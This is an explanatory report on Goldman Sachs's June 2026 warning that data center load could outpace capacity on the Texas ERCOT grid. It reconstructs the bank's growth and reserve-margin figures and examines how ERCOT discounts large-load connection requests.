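# Goldman Sachs's June 2026 warning that data centers are tightening the Texas power grid

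## The Texas grid and what a tight power market is

In June 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs warned that electricity demand on the main Texas grid could outgrow supply, mostly because of data centers. It put demand growth at more than 9% a year and growth in effective capacity at about 6%. Effective capacity is the part of power plants' and batteries' rated output that the grid operator can count on when supply is scarcest. If this gap in growth rates persists, spare supply shrinks and the market becomes tight. A heat wave, a freeze or the failure of a large plant could then cause price spikes or shortages.

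Goldman Sachs was less concerned about Texas a few weeks before its June warning. Its *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), dated May 20, reported elevated reliability risks in the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest markets but only marginal tightening in Texas, where developers plan a great deal of new generation.

### ERCOT, its regulator and its borders

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is the nonprofit that runs the grid and wholesale power market serving most of the state. Its job is to match supply with demand from minute to minute, settle payments between buyers and sellers, and keep the system stable. It doesn't own the power plants or the lines. ERCOT's *Company Profile* lists 27 million customers, about 90% of the state's electric load, more than 55,000 miles of transmission lines and over 1,460 generating units. Demand reached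 a record of about 91 gigawatts (GW) in July 2026, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), the state regulator, oversees ERCOT and the wholesale and retail markets, and sets the rates that owners of power lines may charge. ERCOT usually designs a procedure, and the PUCT decides whether it takes effect. For example, the PUCT approved Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of many large customers seeking to connect to the grid, on June 18, 2026 (ERCOT, 2026).

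Texas has few power links to its neighbors, for reasons that go back to 1935. Until then, many Texas utilities traded electricity across state lines, often with utilities owned by the same national holding companies. Congress then forced those holding companies to simplify or break up, and put interstate wholesale sales under a federal regulator. A utility could avoid that regulator by keeping its lines inside Texas, which had no state utility commission until 1975. Cohn (2022), in *Connecting Past and Future*, disputes the popular story that Texan defiance explains the state's isolation. She points out that some Texas companies kept their interstate links, while utilities in New Jersey and Connecticut also tried to avoid federal regulation. Each company made its choice mostly for business reasons.

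One utility tested the arrangement in 1976 by deliberately sending power to Oklahoma for a few hours. The "Midnight Connection" set off a legal fight that could have brought the whole grid under federal jurisdiction, as The Texas Tribune (2011) recounts. It ended with Texas still separate, plus two ties to the eastern US grid that do not trigger federal regulation of the Texas market. (Federal reliability standards apply in Texas regardless.)

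ERCOT's links to other grids in the United States and Mexico can carry a total of about 1,220 megawatts (MW), according to its chief operating officer, Rickerson (2026). That is little more than 1% of record demand, so Texas has to meet nearly all of its peak from plants inside its own grid. It therefore makes sense to compare Texas demand directly with Texas capacity.

### Power, energy and the hardest hour

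Power is the rate at which customers use electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). Customers on the ERCOT grid used 488 million MWh in 2025, 5.7% more than the year before, according to ERCOT's *2025 State of the Grid* (2026). That averages about 56 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. But demand peaked at 83.7 GW that summer, according to Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026), and the grid needs enough plants to meet that peak, even if some of them run little in April.

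Energy use rose in 2025, but the summer peak stayed below the 85.5 GW of 2023. A growth rate for "demand" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes energy use or peak demand. Reuters' *Texas power demand growth nearly five times the broader US, report says* (2026), for example, reported growth of 9%. That figure is based on data from the equipment maker Hitachi Energy for the six months to March, which do not include the summer peak.

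The hardest hour for the grid to serve can come after demand has peaked. Power plants and batteries must cover the net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. On a hypothetical summer day, demand is 90 GW at 5 p.m. and wind and solar supply 38 GW, leaving a net load of 52 GW. By 9 p.m. demand has fallen to 80 GW, but the sun has set and wind supplies only 12 GW, so the net load has risen to 68 GW and the grid is under more strain.

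This is also why rated capacity, the most a plant can produce under good conditions, is a poor guide to supply. ERCOT's *Fact Sheet* (2025) listed about 40 GW of wind, 33 GW of solar and 14 GW of storage. Together these made up half of the fleet, which implies a total of roughly 175 GW. ERCOT expected about 103 GW from the whole fleet at the summer peak. The record for wind output was 28.6 GW, set in March. Effective capacity estimates how much power will be available in an hour when supply is scarce, and analysts' estimates vary with the hour they choose and how they treat batteries.

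### The reserve margin

The standard measure of the cushion is the reserve margin:

**Reserve margin = (effective capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand × 100%**

A grid with 115 GW of effective capacity and 100 GW of peak demand has a 15% margin. Grid operators typically aim for at least that much, according to an Insurance Journal (2026) report on an earlier Goldman warning that almost all US grids would lack critical spare capacity by 2030.

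The margin has to cover unexpected demand and plant failures. Suppose that in this invented grid unusual heat adds 5 GW to the peak on a day when 6 GW of plants break down. Supply is now 109 GW and demand is 105 GW, so the grid can still meet demand. If it had started with a 5% margin, it would have been 6 GW short.

A margin shrinks quickly when demand grows even slightly faster than capacity. If peak demand in the example grows by 9% a year and effective capacity by 6%, the margin falls from 15% to 11.8% after one year and to 5.8% after three. The actual starting margin matters as much as the growth rates. In December 2025, ERCOT calculated a margin of 18.3% for the peak hour of summer 2026, turning negative from 2028 in its base scenario, according to the Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026).

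### How an energy-only market prices scarcity

Texas has an energy-only market, in which generators earn money for the electricity they deliver (ERCOT, 2025) and for standing by with short-term operating reserves. Some other US grids pay plant owners to promise capacity years ahead, but ERCOT pays no one to maintain a reserve margin. It runs one auction a day ahead and another every five minutes in real time, and takes the cheapest offers that the transmission lines can carry.

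Investors will build a plant that rarely runs only if they expect very high prices during the few hours it operates. A 100 MW plant that sells power for 20 hours a year takes in $60,000 at $30 per MWh and $10 million at $5,000 per MWh.

ERCOT does not simply wait for such prices to appear. Its rules raise them on purpose as reserves shrink. Since December 2025 it has bought energy and reserves together in the same five-minute calculation, using curves that fix how much another megawatt of reserves is worth. The rule change behind those curves, ERCOT's *RTC* (2025), derives them from one formula:

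**Value of extra reserves = (1 − F(R − 3,000)) × value of lost load**

Here R is reserves in MW, and 3,000 MW is the minimum that ERCOT considers necessary to avoid a system-wide failure. F is a cumulative probability curve fitted to reserve data from 2014 to 2025. The term in brackets is an estimate of the chance that an unexpected event will use up all the reserves above the minimum. The value of lost load is an official figure for the cost of a megawatt-hour that customers want and cannot get, currently $5,000. When reserves are plentiful, the chance and the price are both close to zero. At a 2% chance the price is $100 per MWh, and at 50% it is $2,500. Energy prices rise too, because a generator that can sell a megawatt as reserves will not sell it as energy for less.

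Texas has several limits on wholesale power prices. According to the data vendor Yes Energy, generators may offer power at up to $5,000 per MWh in the day-ahead auction and $2,000 in real time, while the system-wide component of the real-time price can reach $5,000. Prices at a particular location can exceed that when power lines are congested. Section 39.160 of the Texas Utilities Code requires an emergency program to start once the high cap has applied for 12 hours within a 24-hour period. An order of the Public Utility Commission of Texas sets the emergency cap at $2,000.

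The ceiling used to be $9,000. Prices reached it in August 2019, according to Axios' *Summer price spikes are a feature of Texas' power market* (2019). Regulators lowered the ceiling after the outages of February 2021. In R Street Institute's *In wake of power outages, Texas lowers price cap for electricity providers*, Beth Garza, a former market monitor for ERCOT, said that a ceiling set too low gives customers less reason to save power when it is short and generators less reason to start their expensive units. She did not think $5,000 was too low.

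The ceiling has hardly mattered lately. McDonald (2026), in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, found that scarcity pricing added an average of two cents per MWh in 2025, the least since ERCOT introduced it, compared with $6.94 in 2022. McDonald heads the independent monitor that watches the market for abuse and bad design. Reserves averaged more than 11,000 MW in 2025, about double their level in 2016 to 2022, mostly because of new solar plants and batteries. ERCOT objects that this count of reserves makes the grid look more secure than it is, since batteries run down and the sun sets. McDonald replies that such weaknesses would show up as shortages, which have become rarer.

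His argument is the stronger one for 2025, but it doesn't settle what happens once demand grows faster. The surplus also creates a risk, because years of low prices in an energy-only market discourage investment that Texas may need in the next few years. McDonald thinks ERCOT makes this worse by holding more reserves than reliability requires, which pushes prices down further.

### What happens when reserves run short

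High prices are supposed to increase supply and lead some customers to use less power. When that isn't enough, ERCOT takes a series of steps. It generally keeps at least 6,500 MW in reserve and starts to use its reliability tools when reserves fall below that level. In the table, the public steps come from ERCOT's guide to its notifications (2025), and the emergency levels come from its *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026).

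| Step | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Weather watch | Severe weather and high demand likely in 3 to 5 days | ERCOT alerts the public but expects normal conditions |
| Voluntary conservation notice | High demand at peak hours | ERCOT asks Texans to use less if they safely can |
| Conservation appeal | Falling reserves could lead to an emergency | ERCOT repeats the request more urgently and asks government offices to cut their use |
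| Emergency level 1 | Reserves below 2,500 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes | ERCOT imports up to 1,220 MW and calls on plants that can switch over from other grids |
| Emergency level 2 | Reserves below 2,000 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes, or low frequency for 15 minutes | Industrial customers under contract cut up to 1,000 MW; utilities lower voltage slightly |
| Emergency level 3 | Reserves below 1,500 MW, or frequency below 59.8 hertz | ERCOT orders controlled outages |

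Frequency appears in the table because it is the grid's most direct sign of trouble. The grid's current alternates at 60 cycles a second, and it slows when demand exceeds supply. If it slows too far, equipment disconnects to protect itself and the entire grid can collapse. To prevent this, ERCOT orders controlled outages, often called rotating outages. It tells each utility how many megawatts to shed, in proportion to the utility's past peak demand, and the utility chooses which neighborhoods lose power.

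ERCOT has given that order four times: for 500 MW in 1989, 1,000 MW in 2006, 4,000 MW in 2011 and 20,000 MW in February 2021. Three of the four came in winter, and none came in the high-summer months that most forecasts focus on. The closest ERCOT has come recently was on September 6, 2023, but it avoided outages. It issued a conservation appeal shortly before 5 p.m. and went to level 2 at about 7:30, around sunset, POWER Magazine reported. That timing fits the net-load problem.

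### Why data centers choose Texas

Developers choose sites mainly by how much power they can get and how soon they can start serving clients, according to Goldman's May analysis. Texas does well on both counts, and ERCOT lists quick grid connections and business-friendly policies among the state's attractions. FactSet (2026) identifies the Stargate campus in Abilene, which serves OpenAI, as the largest new load of 2026. Peak draw at two neighboring substations has risen by about 400 MW this year, a third of the 1.2 GW planned for the site. By ERCOT's rule of thumb, one megawatt supplies 250 homes at peak hours, so the finished campus would draw as much power as 300,000 homes. On August 3, 2026, however, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause in new data center connections pending an audit (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

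Until now, weather has shaped peak electricity demand in Texas. Home air conditioning accounted for almost half of the peak in 2018, according to Axios' *Texas meets grid challenge during record-breaking energy demand* (2018), and that load fades as the evening cools. Data centers draw less than their full capacity on average (Goldman assumes 70%), but their draw changes little with the weather or the time of day. A gigawatt of steady computing adds as much demand on a hot July afternoon as a gigawatt of air conditioning, but it also continues at 9 p.m., when solar output has gone, and before dawn in a February freeze.

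## How to reproduce Goldman's calculation

Goldman sent its June note to clients, and the public source for its figures is a summary on the financial website ZeroHedge. According to that summary, Goldman expects power demand in Texas to grow by 5.2% a year from 2026 to 2030, excluding new medium and large customers, compared with 3.4% a year from 2022 to 2025. Including every new customer that has asked for power would raise growth to 31% a year. Goldman calculates that adding 10% of a 200 GW queue would lift demand growth above 9%, while effective capacity grows by about 6%.

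### Rebuilding the growth rates

Anyone can rebuild the four demand figures from two public sets of numbers. The first is the summer peaks for 2021 to 2025, which Woodfin (2026) gave ERCOT's board in *2026 Summer Weather and Operations Outlook*: 73.7, 80.0, 85.5, 85.2 and 83.7 GW. The second is ERCOT's preliminary forecast, which Vegas (2026) presented in April in *CEO Update*. It has a baseline for each year and a much higher total that includes every new medium or large customer the utilities reported.

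The table starts from a 2025 peak of 83.9 GW, the slightly higher figure in the *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) by Texas RE, which monitors the grid's compliance with reliability standards. The 10% case adds 10% of the gap between ERCOT's two totals to that baseline.

| Summer | Baseline, GW | Growth | With all requests, GW | Growth | With 10% of requests, GW | Growth |
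|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 83.9 | | 83.9 | | 83.9 | |
| 2026 | 98.1 | 16.9% | 112.4 | 34.0% | 99.5 | 18.6% |
| 2027 | 100.9 | 2.8% | 152.9 | 36.1% | 106.1 | 6.6% |
| 2028 | 102.4 | 1.6% | 221.4 | 44.8% | 114.3 | 7.8% |
| 2029 | 105.4 | 2.9% | 278.0 | 25.6% | 122.6 | 7.3% |
| 2030 | 107.3 | 1.8% | 319.7 | 15.0% | 128.5 | 4.8% |
| Average growth | | 5.2% | | 31.1% | | 9.0% |

The averages match the figures in the summary, and the same method gives 3.4% for 2022 to 2025. This is a reconstruction, and Goldman may have calculated the figures differently, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence that all four match. The matches also show that Goldman uses "demand" to mean the summer peak, not energy use over the year.

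Goldman seems to have taken a simple average of the yearly growth rates. The compound growth rate, the more usual measure, is slightly lower, at about 5% for the baseline and 8.9% for the 10% case, but the difference is too small to matter.

### A jump in the first year

The baseline jumps by 17% in 2026 and then grows by about 2.3% a year, so it doesn't grow by 5.2% in any single year. In the 10% case, demand rises by 44.6 GW between 2025 and 2030. Of that, 14.2 GW comes from the baseline's jump in the first summer, 9.2 GW from its growth over the next four years, and 21.2 GW from new customers.

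ERCOT reached its 98 GW figure for 2026 by assuming that large sites already on the grid would ramp up to their full planned draw, according to Texas Scorecard's account of the filing. If they ramped up more slowly, ERCOT expected 90.5 GW. Demand peaked at 91.1 GW on July 22, according to *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026), a bulletin from the federal Energy Information Administration.

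A growth rate that runs from the actual 2025 peak to a forecast for 2030 also mixes new demand with a change in the weather and a change in what ERCOT counts. Woodfin's outlook, which ERCOT's board received at the start of June, forecast a 2026 peak of 92.2 GW. That was 8.5 GW above the 2025 peak, but he listed only about 2.2 GW of added load from crypto mines and other large customers. He expected a hotter summer than 2025, when moderate weather had held the peak down. Large customers had also cut their use by about 4.3 GW in 2025 during the hours that determine their transmission charges, and ERCOT adds those cuts back to its base forecast.

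The 3.4% figure is also a poor measure of the trend, because it averages two years of rapid growth, 8.7% and 6.8%, with two years in which the peak fell slightly. Energy use, which depends much less on one hot afternoon, grew by 5.0% a year from 2021 to 2025, according to ERCOT's annual report (2026). Underlying demand was probably growing faster than 3.4%, so comparing Goldman's two figures overstates the acceleration.

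In the record summer of 2026, the baseline was about 7 GW below ERCOT's figure. If that missing demand appears by 2030, the baseline grows by 4.2% a year from the actual 2026 peak, and the 10% case by 9.0%, as Goldman calculated. If it never appears, the rates are 2.4% and 7.5%. Demand growth in the 10% case still exceeds 6%, but by half as much.

### What the 200 GW measures

The 200 GW that the summary calls a queue doesn't match ERCOT's large-load queue. In April 2026, ERCOT was tracking about 446 GW, including 321 GW for which it had received no studies and about 6 GW already drawing power.

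The likely source is a different count in Vegas's presentation. ERCOT had asked the utilities how much new load they expected from large customers in each year to 2032. Their answers for 2030 add up to 199.5 GW, with 187 GW from data centers, 7.7 GW from crypto mines, and the rest from industry and oil and gas. The utilities reported only 11.4 GW for 2026 and 243 GW for 2032.

Goldman applies its 10% assumption to 200 GW, which gives 20 GW, or only about 4.5% of the whole 446 GW queue. Applying 10% to the whole queue would add 45 GW and give demand growth of about 14% a year.

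ERCOT didn't believe the larger total in the forecast. Its April announcement described the forecast as "not a prediction of what will be built" (ERCOT, 2026), and on May 18 it asked the PUCT to let it use an adjusted version (ERCOT, *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast*, 2026). The 31% was therefore already out of date as a forecast when Goldman used it in June, and it works only as an upper limit from which to take a small share.

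Even 20 GW of new demand would require a construction boom in Texas. Demand would have to grow by 5 GW a year for four years. At the 70% average draw that Goldman Sachs assumes, developers would have to complete about 7 GW of capacity in the state each year, compared with the 8.5 GW added in the whole country in 2025. Developers had already scheduled more than that for Texas alone in 2027, though Goldman expected only about half of the capacity on such schedules to open on time.

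### Changing the inputs

A shorter version of the calculation makes it easier to vary the assumptions. It starts from the 92.2 GW that ERCOT forecast for 2026 and uses this formula:

**2030 peak = 2026 peak × (1 + baseline growth)⁴ + share of requests built × 200 GW**

At 5.2% growth a year, 92.2 GW becomes about 113 GW after four years. Adding 20 GW of new large customers brings the total to 133 GW, which is growth of 9.6% a year. This rate is higher than in the first reconstruction because the shortcut counts some growth twice. The 5.2% average already includes the jump in 2026, but the shortcut applies that average to the four years after the jump. ERCOT's own baseline for 2030 is lower, at 107 GW.

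The table repeats the calculation with three baselines: Goldman's 5.2%, the 3.4% of recent years, and the 2.3% in ERCOT's forecast for the years after 2026. Each cell shows the yearly growth in peak demand from 2026 to 2030. The last column instead shows the share of the 200 GW at which peak demand would grow 6% a year, the same rate as Goldman's figure for effective capacity.

| Baseline growth | 2% of requests built | 5% built | 10% built | 20% built | Share that brings growth to 6% |
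|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 9.6% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| 3.4% | 4.4% | 5.8% | 8.0% | 12.1% | 5.5% |
| 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 7.7% |

Starting from the actual 2026 peak of 91.1 GW changes these rates by about a tenth of a percentage point at most.

With a 5.2% baseline, Goldman's warning hardly depends on the queue. Demand is already growing almost as fast as capacity, so 3.5 GW of new large customers would close the gap, and one or two of the biggest planned campuses could account for much of that demand. The warning depends on how many data centers open if the baseline is 2.3%, because developers would have to build more than 15 GW before demand outpaced supply.

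The lower baseline is better for the years after 2026, because the higher one includes a one-time jump that only partly happened. The conclusion therefore depends on the share of requests that developers build. Demand outgrows 6% capacity growth on all three baselines if developers build 10% of requests, but only on the highest if they build 5%.

The calculation also treats demand and supply as independent, as if data centers would connect whether or not Texas had the power to run them, and changing the inputs doesn't fix this. The consultancy Ascend Analytics assumes the opposite. Wilden (2026) reports in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* that Ascend estimates more than 80% of the new large loads seeking a connection will have no matching generation by 2030. Utility Dive reports that Ascend forecasts a 2030 peak of 120 GW. That is growth of about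 7% a year from the 2026 peak, close to the 10% case with the lowest baseline. If Ascend is right, a shortage of power plants would show up mainly as data centers that open late or go elsewhere, and only partly as a thinner reserve margin.

Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*, reported at the end of July that ERCOT, the grid operator, expected demand to double by 2032. That would require growth of about 12% a year, well above Goldman's figure.

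### From growth rates to a reserve margin

With demand growing by 9% a year and effective capacity by 6%, the reserve margin shrinks according to this formula:

**Margin after n years = (1 + starting margin) × (1.06 ÷ 1.09)ⁿ − 1**

A grid that starts with a 15% margin has 2.9% left after four years and none after five. According to Interactive Brokers, Goldman estimated in an earlier report that spare capacity across the United States was 19%, down from 26% five years before and close to the critical level of 15%.

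Texas probably starts with a larger margin. ERCOT calculated 18.3% for summer 2026, which would fall to 5.8% by 2030. But 15% may be too low a target for a grid with so much wind and solar power. In July, ERCOT (2026) reported that it had provisionally set its summer benchmark at 22% for a national reliability assessment. By that standard, Texas was short before this growth began, and it would need a margin of about 36% in 2026 to have 22% left in 2030.

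The result is just as sensitive to capacity growth. With demand growing at 9% a year, each extra percentage point of yearly capacity growth adds about 4 points to the margin after four years. A 15% starting margin would fall to 6.8% if effective capacity grew by 7% a year instead of 6%, and to slightly below zero if it grew by 5%.

If peak demand reaches 120 GW, Ascend's more modest forecast, and effective capacity grows by 6%, a 15% margin in 2026 falls to roughly 10% to 12% in 2030, depending on whether the calculation starts from the actual or the forecast peak. That is still tight by Goldman's standard, but well above 2.9%.

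### Could Texas reach 39% of US peak demand?

According to the ZeroHedge summary, Texas could account for 39% of US peak demand by 2030, up from 11%. The 11% is right. *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* (Mey, 2025) reports a peak of 759 GW for the 48 contiguous states in July 2025, and the Texas peak that summer was 84 GW.

The 39% doesn't follow from Goldman's growth rates. Five years of 31% growth would take Texas from 83.7 GW to 323 GW. The rest of the country peaked at about 675 GW in 2025. Even if that peak didn't grow, the national total would be 998 GW and Texas's share 32%. ERCOT's own figure for 2030 with every request included, 320 GW, also gives a 32% share. If demand elsewhere grew by 2% a year, Texas's share would be 30%.

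For Texas to reach 39% while demand in the rest of the country stayed flat, its peak would have to be about 432 GW. That is far above even ERCOT's unadjusted total of 368 GW for 2032.

Two mistakes would each produce a share of about 39%. One is to divide ERCOT's 320 GW by a forecast of US demand that leaves out the Texas surge. A national peak that grows by 1.5% a year reaches about 820 GW in 2030, and 320 GW is 39% of that. But if Texas used 320 of those 820 GW, demand in the rest of the country would have to fall by a quarter. The other mistake is to apply the 31% growth rate for six years instead of five, which gives 423 GW and a share of 38.5%. Without the full note, it's impossible to tell whether Goldman made either mistake or whether the summary left out a condition that would explain the number.

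The claim is for a scenario in which developers build everything they have requested. If they build 10% of that, Texas would account for about 16% of US peak demand in 2030, assuming demand in the rest of the country stays flat, and less if it grows. The error doesn't affect the warning about the reserve margin, because that warning doesn't use Texas's share of US demand.

### Goldman's other statements in 2026

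In 2026, Goldman employees made several statements about power supply, some of which seem to conflict with the June note. In January, Samantha Dart, the bank's co-head of global commodities research, gave the warning about almost all US grids, telling an energy conference in Miami, "We aren't adding enough capacity" (Carrier Management, 2026). The June calculation fits her warning because it covers the same period and applies the same concern to one grid.

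Although Dart was one of its three authors, the May 20 analysis is harder to reconcile with the June note because it forecast only marginal tightening in Texas.

Most of the difference comes from the time period covered. The May analysis ends in 2027, and in the reconstructed 10% case demand grows by 6.6% between the summers of 2026 and 2027. If capacity grew by 6%, a 15% margin would slip to 14.4%, which is indeed marginal. New customers add more demand in 2028 and 2029, when the utilities' reported requests rise fastest. The methods also differ. For the May analysis, Goldman used a database of individual data centers, with permits and satellite images of construction, and reduced the scheduled capacity to allow for delays. The June figures appear to be based on what customers told utilities they wanted. The May analysis is therefore stronger evidence about the next year or so, but it has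 little bearing on 2030 because many of the data centers due to open by then had not started construction.

Other parts of the bank discuss power as an obstacle to AI companies rather than the reliability of a grid. Goldman Sachs Alternatives, which invests in assets such as infrastructure, argued in a May paper that power generation, grid equipment, cooling and related services are the physical chokepoints for AI, although they earn only about 10% of AI's profits, Fortune (2026) reported. In October Jason Tofsky, who co-wrote that paper, called power "probably the forever bottleneck" in a report from Goldman's investment bankers. *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) describes Goldman's forecast that data centers worldwide will use 170% more power in 2030 than in 2025, with more than 60% of the growth in the United States.

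The October report weakens the case for the 10% assumption, though it doesn't contradict the June note, because a bottleneck holds back data centers as well as power plants. Mills reports that developers had canceled or significantly delayed 86 projects since January, 76 of them directly linked to local opposition. Each project that fails in Texas reduces demand on the grid, even if it fails for lack of power.

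Goldman's expectations for construction have nevertheless remained high. In late November it said another 52 GW of US data center capacity could come online in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). In May, the figure for capacity scheduled to open in 2027 was 36 GW.

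## How to estimate how much of the requested demand will be built

ERCOT's large-load queue lists customer sites that want to connect to the grid and would draw at least 75 MW. The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, Latitude Media reported. By June 2026 it had reached about 474 GW, more than five times the record peak demand, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state senators.

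A single wave of applications accounts for much of the recent growth. ERCOT's March *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) lists 137 new submissions totaling about 140 GW by 2036, or roughly 1 GW each. Data centers' share of the queue has also grown. In late 2025, data centers made up 73% of the queue, crypto mines 9%, and hydrogen production and industry most of the rest, according to *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025). By June 2026, the data center share was about 90%.

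Very little of this load is running. By March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW to start drawing power. The sites' individual peaks for the month added up to 3,883 MW, and the most they drew at the same moment was 3,801 MW. In its April report, ERCOT (2026) counted 5.9 GW in operation and 3.2 GW approved but not yet running. The 5.9 GW seems to add up each site's highest draw on record, while the March figure covers a single month, so operating load probably didn't grow by 2 GW in a month.

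The operating load is about 1% of the whole queue, but this is a poor estimate of how much will be built, because most of the requests are too new for anyone to have built them. lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's queue reports, calls the ratio "a 0.9% funnel from request to reality". It also lists 38.1 GW in the queue in September 2022, which makes a fairer comparison. The load operating in April 2026 equals 15% of that older queue, and the load approved by then equals 24%. These shares are rough, since some of the operating sites joined the queue later and some of the 2022 requests were not yet due. Still, they suggest that 1% is much too low.

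### Why requests exceed demand

Developers often apply in several regions at once and go ahead only at the best site, according to Goldman Sachs. One planned data center can therefore appear in several queues. Latitude Media reported that requests for load, unlike requests to connect power plants, had no standard transparency rules, and that industry experts suspected large AI companies of filing many requests and waiting to see which worked out. Senate Bill 6 (SB6), the Texas law of June 2025 on large loads, makes customers disclose similar requests within Texas. That should expose duplicates within the state, but not applications in other states.

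Other requests are still at an early stage. Vegas's July count identifies them better than the 321 GW that ERCOT listed without studies in April, which also includes load that ERCOT had studied and could not approve. To enter Batch Zero, ERCOT's joint study of large loads, a project needed an existing engineering study and a computer model of how the site would behave on the grid. Vegas reported that 315 projects, with 274 GW, had no qualifying study, and that another 47, with 20 GW, had a study but submitted no model. Together they account for 59% of the load in his count. They can still try for a later batch, but few are likely to be drawing power by 2030.

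Even a real project usually draws less power than it requests. Developers ask for the most a site might need, well above the 70% average use that Goldman assumes. In ERCOT's March figures, approved sites drew 43% of their approved load, or 65% if each site is measured by its highest draw on record. Part of the gap arises because developers open large campuses in stages, so a site that connects in 2028 may not reach full size until after 2030. In August, 17 data centers and crypto mines needed only ERCOT's final approval to start up, but ERCOT (2026) expected their combined peak of 6,608 MW to build up over five years.

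The schedules are also optimistic. When the queue was a little over 200 GW, it already contained 80 projects of more than 1 GW each, and most projects aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. The whole country added only 8.5 GW in 2025. Goldman estimates that a typical data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits, and that shortages of equipment and labor are the most common causes of delay.

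### How unsigned projects entered the forecast

The Texas legislature brought many of these projects into grid planning with House Bill 5066 in 2023. The law requires ERCOT to plan for load that an officer of a transmission utility vouches for in a letter, even if the customer hasn't signed a connection agreement. Developers can now build large sites faster than planners can study and approve the power lines to serve them (ERCOT 2026), so the lines would come too late if ERCOT waited for signed agreements.

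But officer letters also inflated the forecast. In 2025 the utilities projected 218 GW of demand for 2031, up from 150 GW in the forecast they submitted a year earlier. ERCOT's *Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025) attributes the increase to data centers in officer letters.

An early forecast that included contracts and officer letters, ERCOT (2024), predicted that energy use would grow by 9.9% in 2025 and 19.5% in 2026. Actual growth in 2025 was 5.7%. Full figures for 2026 aren't available yet, but 19.5% looks unattainable. Average demand in the week ending August 22 was only 10% above the highest weekly average of summer 2025, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (2026).

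ERCOT responded by discounting the letters. With the PUCT's permission, it used two factors in its 2025 transmission plan, which it took from historical trends. It counted 55.4% of the load in officer letters, and for data centers it multiplied the result by a further 49.8%:

**100 MW × 55.4% × 49.8% = 27.6 MW**

The discount cut the 2031 forecast from 218 GW to 159 GW. It applied only to officer letters, so signed agreements still counted in full.

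### ERCOT's forecasts in 2026

The April 2026 forecast had no such discount and reached 367.79 GW for 2032. The Sierra Club lists the forecast's six parts: economic growth, electric vehicles, rooftop solar, flexible loads, signed large-load contracts and officer letters. Without the new medium and large customers, demand would reach about 111 GW in 2032, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?* (2026). New data centers account for more than 235 GW of the rest, or nearly two-thirds of the whole forecast.

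ERCOT made clear in its announcement that it did not believe this number. State rules had required ERCOT to produce it from the utilities' data but also let ERCOT request a change based on "actual historical realization rates or other objective, credible, independent information", Texas Scorecard reported. The PUCT told ERCOT to come back with a more reasonable number.

In May, ERCOT offered the PUCT two methods. One was a realization rate, based on how many of the large computing sites ERCOT had asked about in 2025 had connected, counting only those due to connect by March 1, 2026. The other was to use the large loads that qualified for Batch Zero. ERCOT recommended the second method because the industry had examined Batch Zero's criteria more closely and because the Batch Zero study would produce a plan for building power lines.

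On June 18 the PUCT chose Batch Zero and told ERCOT to use the "base load" in it. The base load consists of mature projects with finished studies, which will receive all the capacity they requested. ERCOT will study a second group, the "studied load", to see how much of it the grid can serve.

The base load method is sensible for planning power lines but weaker as a forecast of demand. It counts every project above a threshold in full and leaves out the rest, whereas a realization rate would have allowed for some projects failing. But that rate would have relied on a small group of early projects, which may be a poor guide to the much larger campuses due around 2030.

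The Texas Tribune reported that Vegas told senators on July 29 that demand could reach 175 GW in 2032. The new method probably explains that figure. *Texas power demand could double with data center surge* (Webb, 2026) reports that at least 65 GW of the increase would come from large projects, almost all data centers. Vegas's slides show 65 GW in 150 projects that were eligible as base load, and adding the 111 GW of other demand in the April forecast gives 176 GW.

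If this is how ERCOT reached the figure, it could be wrong in either direction. ERCOT had yet to decide whether another 49 projects, with 25 GW, were base load, and including them would raise the total to about 200 GW. The figure also leaves out 114 GW of studied load, some of which will presumably connect by 2032. But it assumes that developers will build every base load project and use all the power they requested. The total depends heavily on that assumption. Applying the 27.6% factor from 2025 would reduce the 65 GW to 18 GW and lower total demand in 2032 by 46 GW, to 129 GW. That discount is probably too large, since ERCOT calculated the factor for less mature projects.

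The 175 GW figure for 2032 is not an adopted forecast. ERCOT planned to calculate one in mid-August, after classifying the Batch Zero projects, but the governor's audit delayed the final classification, and ERCOT recommended holding back the forecast until it had final numbers. Its report on the projects' eligibility is due on December 10, 2026, and a new forecast is unlikely before then. In September, Utility Dive cited an ERCOT forecast of 154 GW by 2035, which is probably an older forecast because it is lower than the figure for 2032.

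### How other forecasters discount the requests

According to Utility Dive, Ascend Analytics' forecast of 120 GW for 2030 assumes delays and a 55.4% success rate for proposed loads. ERCOT applied the same rate to officer letters in 2025, so Ascend probably took it from ERCOT, and the two should not count as independent evidence.

Ascend gets 120 GW for 2030 by applying the success rate and also limiting demand to what new power plants can serve. The success rate alone would bring total demand to more than 200 GW, because utilities expect about 200 GW of new large loads by 2030, and 55.4% of that is 111 GW. Ascend's forecast has risen by only 1 GW since 2025, when Energy-Storage.news' *ERCOT's projected load growth 'unrealistic and impossible', Ascend Analytics says* reported it as 119 GW, even though the queue has grown enormously since then.

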